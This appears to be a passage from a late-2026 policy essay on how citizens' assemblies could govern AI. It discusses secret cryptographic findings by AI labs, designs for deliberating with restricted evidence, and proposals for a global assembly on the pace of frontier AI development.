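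On 2 December, the NSA and two other federal bodies warned the public that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes the NSA's accompanying guidance, which told operators of sensitive government systems to remove several encryption methods, some of them common on websites and in cryptocurrencies. The agency did not say whether anyone had broken these methods, and it was unclear whether the warning referred to Anthropic's lattice results, which had come out two days earlier. The warning frightened people without giving them enough information to judge the danger. Bitcoin fell sharply, and *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

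### Disclosure and discovery

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, wants companies to be careful about what they publish but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people trust modern cryptography because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it. She also doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain a mathematical discovery, so she thinks a pause would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. Her argument doesn't depend on trusting her, though she has an interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

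Her distinction is useful, but it assumes that companies can keep a discovery secret. If China can steal unpublished findings, as the intelligence officials fear, making the discovery creates a danger even if nobody publishes it. Poor security at laboratories therefore strengthens the case for a pause, though it is weaker when rivals are close behind. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If the same gap applies to cryptography, which is uncertain, the pause has already used up most of the lead.

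The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian objected more bluntly, telling Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Sam Altman of OpenAI thought the government was right to decide "who sees what when". Both could be correct, since a government can have the right to restrict information even if the restriction won't work.

As of 7 December, the press reports mentioned no role for Congress, a court or any group of citizens in these decisions. It is easy to defend keeping the attack methods secret, but much harder to defend keeping the rule secret, because citizens can't debate a rule they don't know exists. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, although a White House official had earlier denied that the government approves releases. He compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" but considers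 it smart and proactive, which may be true, though outsiders have no way to check.

A more open precedent is the study group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university representatives convened after the NSA raised concerns about academic cryptography. In 1981 the group recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication. One member, George Davida, published a dissent. The group had no lay members either, but anyone could read the proposal and the case against it.

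Citizens could discuss several current questions without being shown how an attack works. These include how long anyone may hide a weakness from the people whose data it exposes, and whether an agency that also breaks codes should see it first.

### Dividing the work

*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026), written before the cryptography dispute became public, offers a way to separate such questions from those that need secret evidence. The essay divides AI governance into four tasks, which could apply to cryptography as follows.

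| Task | Who does it | A question from the cryptography dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Values | A citizens' assembly | How much risk is acceptable, and whose losses matter most? |
| Diagnosis | Specialists | Does the attack work, and how much computing would it need? |
| Emergency response | Officials, within limits an assembly helped to set beforehand | Which research should stop this month? |
| Review | A citizens' assembly | Did officials respect the limits? |

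Xiyue would not give diagnosis to assemblies, because it must be done quickly and requires specialized knowledge, and because sharing the evidence with members could create information hazards. This split between values and diagnosis resembles Kitcher's division of labour between citizens and scientists.

Xiyue's scheme is a good start, but it gives whoever makes the diagnosis a lot of power over the rest of the process. Suppose an assembly allows officials to halt research only when it poses a "grave and immediate" danger. Specialists then decide whether research on a particular weakness meets that standard, using evidence citizens can't see. The NSA would be a particularly awkward choice for this job because it has its own uses for unpublished weaknesses. The designs below mainly try to limit how far specialists can abuse this power.

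### Principles set in advance

An assembly could meet before any particular secret exists and set rules for when secrecy is acceptable, so everything it hears could be public. Software security already has such rules. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Anyone can check the dates to see whether the team followed its rule.

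Cryptography would need longer limits because replacing it is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to move their systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027, while an executive order gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish. An assembly could choose a limit in this range or require a judge to approve any extension. It should avoid a principle such as "balance openness and security", which is too vague for any official to violate.

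A shared rule would also help when several companies find the same thing. Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses separately. If five companies each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication was safe, there would be about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one would publish. This problem, which Bostrom and two colleagues called the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper, is a good reason not to leave the decision to each company.

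The drawback is that citizens give up any say in the actual case. They may also set limits they would reject once they saw what the limits meant. Organizers could reduce this problem by letting members practise on old cases. The H5N1 papers are now public, so an assembly could receive roughly what the biosecurity board knew in December 2011, vote, and then learn what the board learned the following March.

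### Jurors sworn to secrecy

A second possibility is to show the evidence to a few citizens and forbid them to repeat it. Criminal courts sometimes do this. In some trials, jurors have seen a secret document while the public in the courtroom has not. US federal procedures don't require jurors to have a security clearance. A 1980 US law also lets a judge replace classified evidence with a summary if the defendant can still make substantially the same defence.

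A jury on dangerous research would be too large to keep most secrets. If each of *n* members independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The 1% is invented, but at any such risk, adding members to make the jury more representative also makes a leak more likely.

| Members | Chance of a leak | Margin of error on a 60–40 vote |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11% | about 28 points |
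| 21 | 19% | about 21 points |
| 40 | 33% | about 15 points |
| 100 | 63% | about 10 points |

The government could lower the chance of a leak by vetting members, but this would make their selection less random. In 1978, two British journalists and a former soldier went on trial under the Official Secrets Act. Their lawyers learned that the prosecution had vetted the potential jurors, and the foreman turned out to have served in the SAS, an army special forces regiment. The judge discharged the jury after the story appeared on television. Clearances would also exclude most foreigners and perhaps many of the people who trust the government least, whom a mini-public seems best able to reassure.

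Even an honest jury loses most of what it could offer outsiders if it must work in secret. In a criminal trial, the public at least knows the law and the charge. Here the jurors would be making the rule, and they could not explain their reasons publicly. Lafont's complaint about blind deference would fully apply. Such a jury might still usefully catch officials who exaggerate a danger, but it would be better suited to checking such claims than to deciding on a permanent ban.

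### Summaries vetted by opposing experts

Organizers could instead give an ordinary public assembly a summary written by specialists who have seen all the restricted information. The specialists should include some who want the research to continue and some who want it stopped, and they should have to agree on the wording or publish their disagreement.

The handling of the lattice results shows how part of this can work. On 16 November, Anthropic gave its findings to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group. Two weeks later the group published its own assessment, which explained that attacking today's standards this way would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, and advised organizations to keep adopting those standards. A lay person could follow most of the assessment, and it was far more useful than the official warning of 2 December.

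But Anthropic chose whom to show the findings to, and CIRG openly welcomes such research by AI companies, so the group was independent but not opposed to the work. Anyone could also check its assessment once the mathematics was public. If the findings had stayed secret, the public would have had to trust the experts. Experts in a small field may also share an interest in keeping the field going, as Osterholm's critics and allies on the biosecurity board largely did.

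In some British national security cases, a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, sees the secret evidence and challenges it for the person affected, but normally can't discuss it with that person afterwards. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled that terrorism suspects whose movements were restricted under control orders must be told enough about the allegations to answer them. A similar standard for restrictions on research would require giving the affected scientists a summary detailed enough for them to reply.

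An assembly that relies on summaries loses the chance to ask about something every expert overlooked. The summaries also have to be vague when the general idea is itself dangerous (an "idea hazard"), because describing what kind of attack is possible may reveal the important part.

### Review after the secret expires

The fourth design leaves the decision to officials and has citizens examine it later. In 1994 President Bill Clinton set up a committee of mostly experts to investigate radiation experiments on people that US agencies had sponsored between 1944 and 1974. The committee obtained large numbers of previously secret documents and found that officials had sometimes kept information secret to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits rather than to protect national security. A review should uncover such motives, but many of the people in the experiments had died by then.

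A review therefore cannot protect anyone from the original decision. It can influence later decisions, because officials who expect an assembly to read their reasons have some motive to write down good ones. For this to work, the law has to require officials to keep the records, and it has to fix the date of the review in advance so that they cannot postpone it indefinitely.

Cryptography suits this design fairly well, since an attack loses most of its value once everyone has replaced the weak system. Some danger would remain, because adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, according to the NSA. A method for making a virus more contagious stays dangerous for as long as people can catch the virus. Reviewers of a decision to withhold such a method might have to keep it secret for that whole time, but they could publish the officials' estimates, votes and dissents.

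## Proposals for a citizens' assembly on the pace of frontier AI

A limit on how fast companies build frontier AI would raise the same problem of secret evidence and would do little unless two rival governments respected it. In September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, proposed a global citizens' assembly on the question, independent of governments and AI companies. A month earlier, Landemore had published a broader plan for asking people around the world what they want from AI. Nobody has carried out either proposal.

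### The race as a stag hunt

Landemore and Tang describe two races, one inside the other. Companies race each other, and so do the United States and China. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A company or country that slows down alone may hand its rival the lead.
2. "If we slow down, China wins" is the main argument in the United States against binding rules, so the race between countries protects the race between companies.
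3. A shared slowdown would still be better for each side than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader.
4. What prevents the slowdown is therefore distrust, and the remedy is assurance that the others will hold back, not a world authority that forces them to.

The payoffs below are invented, but they have the structure of a stag hunt. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one.

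| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither side can gain by changing its own choice. If both slow down, a side that starts racing drops from 4 to 3. If both race, a side that slows down drops from 2 to 0. Both sides prefer the first equilibrium, but they can stay in the second indefinitely.

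If the US government thinks China will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Slowing down is the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds. With these numbers, a government that is 60% sure its rival will slow down will still race, even though it would prefer that both slow down.

### Verification and a credible witness

Landemore and Tang think assurance needs both verification and a witness all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access to their systems, much like an employee's. Landemore and Tang object that because the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, the arrangement can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

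Verification is less developed than this suggests. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

An assembly can't fill this gap, because a hundred lay people can't tell whether a data centre is training a forbidden model. They would depend on inspectors, and their independence would count for little if the inspectors weren't independent too. The assembly could more usefully choose the inspectors, insist that they publish their findings, and set the thresholds that companies now set for themselves. Setting thresholds partly means judging what risk is acceptable, which Xiyue also considers a good task for assemblies.

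Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union verified the destruction of their intermediate-range missiles without a neutral witness, by sending their own inspectors to each other's sites. If American and Chinese inspectors could enter each other's data centres, neither government would have much need for an assembly's assurances. Without that access, it is hard to see why either would accept those assurances instead. A public witness may matter more to people who have no inspectors, such as voters and the governments of smaller countries.

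In an earlier proposal, *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) wanted the United Nations to commission a global assembly on AI. The assembly would agree on boundaries for AI and a universal bill of rights, and local assemblies would turn these into policies for their own countries. Stakeholder groups, including leaders in AI, would design and run the process with former members of citizens' assemblies from rich and poor countries. This would give the industry a role in designing a body that would limit it, which fits badly with the independence that Landemore and Tang now call for.

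### Whether it is really a stag hunt

In the table, racing while the other side slows down is worth 3. If it were worth 5, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do better by racing no matter what the other did, so both would end up with 2 instead of the 4 they would get if both slowed down. Perfect verification would not help, because a government certain that its rival would slow down would have the most to gain from racing.

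Whether governments face a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much they value winning and how dangerous they think racing is. Suppose a shared success is worth 100, a catastrophe is worth 0, and a joint slowdown carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, so it is worth 95 on average. If racing alone carries a 25% risk, a government prefers the joint slowdown unless it values winning alone at more than about 127. If it thinks the risk of racing alone is only 10%, that threshold falls to about 106, and a fairly small preference for winning alone over sharing success turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

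The two governments may not rank the outcomes the same way. Donald Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins suggests that the White House values winning alone very highly. Landemore and Tang's claim that nobody prefers the hare is plausible to anyone who shares their view of the danger, but it assumes that view is right, which other people dispute. Better evidence about the risk might therefore do more to encourage restraint than a better witness.

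Eight days earlier, Tang (2026) had put the problem a little differently in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, arguing that voluntary pledges let an unconstrained rival pull ahead of whoever stops first, and that breaking the deadlock requires shared rules. Tang's example was the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The protocol is good evidence that countries can agree to give up a profitable technology. But besides reassuring them, it restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made defecting more expensive. Penalties like this can solve a prisoner's dilemma, not only a stag hunt.

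Repeating the choice can also help. Suppose racing alone is worth 5, the sides choose again each year, and each would race permanently once the other had cheated. Cheating then gains 1 point in the first year and loses 2 in every later year, so restraint is at least as good as cheating if the chance of another round is one in three or higher. But this reason for restraint doesn't apply to a government that expects a single burst of progress to settle the contest, because it doesn't expect another round.

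The race between companies is easier to slow because a national government can make a slowdown compulsory and fine any company that doesn't comply. The government doesn't need to know which game best describes the companies' incentives. It does need the will to legislate, and a citizens' assembly could at least make legislating politically safer.

### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore would prefer a global process held in person in as many countries as possible, but doubts there is time. Her August plan therefore starts with a quick process and replaces it in stages.

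| Tier | How people take part | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Consultation through AI models | Chatbots ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it | An interim draft within months, with regional differences shown separately |
| 2. Online deliberation | People from around the world talk to one another in real time, with AI facilitators | A richer text that tests and sometimes replaces the first |
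| 3. Assemblies | Local and national assemblies, ideally with referendums, feed into a global citizens' assembly | A decision to ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts |

The first tier relies on the companies' reach. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Google's Gemini and Meta AI are about as large. Landemore points out that no government or broadcaster has ever had two-way contact with so many people at once.

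She concedes that the users may not represent humanity, which would limit their draft's legitimacy. She cites an *Economist* investigation that compared 25 frontier models with surveys from 88 countries and found that some models were more secular or more individualist than any society on Earth. She also concedes that outsiders can't easily see how a model turns millions of answers into a text. Several models debating one another would leave more of a record, but a small number of companies would still control them all.

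On representativeness, she replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected them instead of starting again. But the United States took 133 years from drafting its constitution to guarantee women the vote nationally, and a mistaken rule about what AI may do could cause lasting damage long before anyone corrected it.

The first tier would also probably include few people from mainland China, where OpenAI, Google and Meta don't offer their chatbots. That omission is awkward for an assembly on the pace of AI, because China is one of the two countries in the race. Landemore does appeal to Chinese technology leaders to join, but a Chinese company's chatbot has to follow the government's rules on political speech, and users might reasonably be careful about what they told it.

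The resulting constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. She admits that many signatories violate the declaration daily. She expects those who refuse to take part to lose access to joint safety research and to favourable arrangements for chips and computing. Governments would have to impose these penalties, and the United States and its allies control most of the supply of advanced chips. The threat is therefore least credible against the United States, which builds most of the leading models.

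A declaration that gains authority over decades would suit the question of what AI is for, but it is poorly suited to the pace of development, where each side has to be confident this year that the other is complying.

### When AI runs the deliberation

Deliberation projects differ in how much they delegate to AI. In a Seoul project described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*, AI sorts and summarizes comments from the public, but 50 randomly selected residents deliberate on climate policy themselves. Habermolt, a system from Singapore, is at the other extreme. Its AI agent learns a user's views and argues for them online, and the user can read and correct what the agent said. Sending an agent saves time, but if Manin was right that people form their preferences while they argue, the user misses the most important part of deliberation.

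In 2024, according to Tang, Taiwan's government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers asking what to do about fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used deepfakes. It then chose 447 people to deliberate online at tables of about ten. An AI system showed transcripts, encouraged quiet members to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds.

An idea went forward only if everyone at a table could live with it, so Tang says the most drastic proposals never get past the table. That rule was probably a useful filter for advertising regulation, but it could decide the outcome in advance on the pace of AI. If 20% of people could not live with a pause and nobody changed their mind, only about 11% of tables of ten (0.8¹⁰) would have no objectors. The proposal would fail at nearly nine tables in ten even though 80% of people could accept it. Unrestricted racing would fail too,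 leaving mostly moderate safeguards in the report.

DeliberationBench tries to measure whether AI pushes people towards its own opinions, using a standard that supporters of democracy might accept. In a randomized experiment, 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with frontier models, and the researchers compared their changes in opinion with those in earlier deliberative polls. The models had a substantial influence, and they tended to increase support for the same proposals that had gained support when people deliberated with one another.

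This is encouraging, since the models could easily have shifted people's views in some other direction. But an overall correlation can hide a bias on a few subjects, and regulation of the model's own developer is the obvious concern. Before using AI for this purpose, organizers should run the same comparison on proposals to slow down AI, with models from several rival companies and a group that talks only to people.

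People may also refuse to take part in deliberation that uses AI. In a 2025 paper, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch reported an experiment in which 1,850 people in Germany read about deliberation with tasks performed by either AI or humans. Respondents were less willing to join the AI version and expected it to be of lower quality. The difference was larger among people who saw AI as risky.

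That last finding is a serious problem for a consultation about AI. Suppose, using invented rates, that half the public is worried about AI, and that 10% of the worried and 15% of the rest agree to talk to a chatbot about it. Only 40% of the participants would be worried. As with the open questionnaire in "GM Nation?", more responses would not remove the skew. Organizers could reduce it by offering a human interviewer or a paper form.

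### Who convenes it and who writes the question

Landemore suggests that the heads of AI companies may currently be the people best placed to start a global deliberation. They have the users, the money and the software, but they also have a large stake in the outcome. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying that people should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. The deliberation would have to settle how many bad things to accept and for which benefits, so a company that already has an answer is a poor choice to run it.

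The bias could also favour a pause, since a company in the lead might welcome one that held its rivals in place, while a company catching up would dread it. A company could get much of what it wanted by choosing the question, without falsifying anything. When OpenAI invited proposals for democratic input in 2023, its example questions included how a model should represent disputed views. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* objected that this was "too anodyne". *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* makes a related complaint about Anthropic's public constitution, which changed no other part of the model's development.

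Landemore proposes that the United Nations convene the final assembly and guarantee that the companies that began the process do not end up owning it. But by then the companies' models would have written the first draft, and later participants might spend most of their time amending it. It would be safer if, from the start, the companies provided money and technical access while an independent body wrote the questions, chose the models and published the raw answers.

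Democracy Without Borders published a proposal by Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas for a global citizens' assembly to replace or join the appointed members of OpenAI's board. Unlike the other proposals, this would give citizens power over a company's decision to train a model. It wouldn't end the race, though, because if the citizens on one company's board voted to slow down, that company would fall behind competitors that didn't.

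The assembly's question about pace will have to specify what should slow down. Tang (2026), in *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, compares AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang would let translation and other uses known to be safe accelerate, and would shift computing power to them from the unknown territory beyond rockets. This proposal is more precise than a call to slow AI, but general-purpose models make it hard to apply. The same training run can improve a model's ability to translate and its ability to attack computer networks, so the assembly would need to base a limit on dangerous abilities or computing power rather than intended use.

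The assembly could also ask its American and Chinese members, "Should your country slow down if inspectors confirm that the other has?" The answer is yes in a stag hunt and no in a prisoner's dilemma. Their answers would show whether informed people in both countries prefer joint restraint, even if their governments might not.

Neither the companies nor any single government should choose all the witnesses. The organizers could let the United States and China each nominate some, include experts who oppose any slowdown, and let assembly members choose the rest once they know what testimony is missing.

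### Why Washington or Beijing would listen

The United Nations has the widest membership of any possible convener, but it is not independent of governments. António Guterres, who has repeatedly called for human control of AI, is leaving after a decade as Secretary-General, and *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of his successor as critical. The United States and China can each veto any candidate for the post in the Security Council, so a Secretary-General who owed the job to both might be reluctant to convene an assembly that could condemn either.

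In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a UN meeting that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. China is friendlier to international institutions and proposed a world AI cooperation organization in 2025, but its members would be governments.

A global lottery would give China about 17 of 100 seats and the United States about 4, an imbalance that would not help the proposal. American officials would also suspect that Chinese members could not speak freely, and a secret ballot would only partly address this. Organizers could give the two countries equal numbers of seats, but each American would then have about four times the representation of each Chinese citizen.

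An assembly might still put public pressure on both governments. If American and Chinese members heard the same evidence and agreed on a verified slowdown, politicians in either country would find it harder to claim that the other side's people would never accept one. This would be most useful in the United States, where voters can punish a government that ignores them. Someone would have to keep up the pressure after the assembly ended. *AI and democratic publics* argues that debates about AI and democracy focus too much on sortition and deliberation and neglect enduring publics, which shape how people act together over time. Unions, parties and campaign groups could hold a government to a slowdown for years.

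### The organizations already at work

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation a regular part of international AI governance. About 30 organizations support it, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Global Citizens' Assembly. In July 2026 it held events in Geneva and published a white paper and recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum. In September it ran workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to hold their own assemblies. This work is preparatory, and the campaign has not announced a UN commitment to act on citizens' conclusions.

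The Global Citizens' Assembly has more experience. It grew out of a pilot in 2021, when 100 people from around the world met online to discuss the climate crisis. The organizers picked places by a lottery weighted by population and asked local groups to recruit candidates there. The members deliberated for about 68 hours over 11 weeks, with interpreters, which is good evidence that a global assembly is feasible. They presented an interim declaration at that year's UN climate conference in Glasgow, but their final sessions took place after the conference had ended, and there is little sign that the assembly influenced the outcome.

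Supporters planned to launch a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly at a UN summit in September 2024, but the assembly does not appear to have taken up the pace of frontier AI. The global meeting on genome editing, which had a simpler subject and several years' head start, never took place because its organizers could not raise enough money.

Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists two cheaper designs: a network of local dialogues that follow a common framework, and an expert group that would pay existing assemblies to discuss AI. A standing climate assembly, for example, could consider AI's environmental effects. Either design would be easier to start than a single global meeting, but separate American and Chinese dialogues would give the two sides no chance to persuade each other.

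### Whether there is time

Deliberation need not take long. According to *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, a good mini-public involves between 40 and 800 people, who often spend 40 hours (about one working week) or more on the subject. Most of the delay comes from raising money, recruiting members, agreeing on the briefing and waiting for an authority to respond. Taiwan, where the government was interested, moved quickly. Its assembly on fraudulent advertisements met in March 2024, and by July the legislature had passed a law requiring large platforms to verify their advertisers. France's climate convention, by contrast, took about nine months to produce its proposals.

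Nine months is a long time to wait for an assembly's decision when, by some estimates, Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. A standing assembly would be faster, because organizers could recruit and train members before anyone needed a decision. It could also set conditions in advance, such as the test results that should trigger a slowdown, and leave officials to apply them.

The other solution is to pause frontier AI development until the assembly has voted, as Cambridge suspended the disputed experiments in 1976 until its residents' board had reported. Each side would give up much less in a joint three-month pause than in an open-ended one, so the two sides would need less trust in each other. They would still need some, because the United States could lose its entire lead before the assembly voted if it paused alone.
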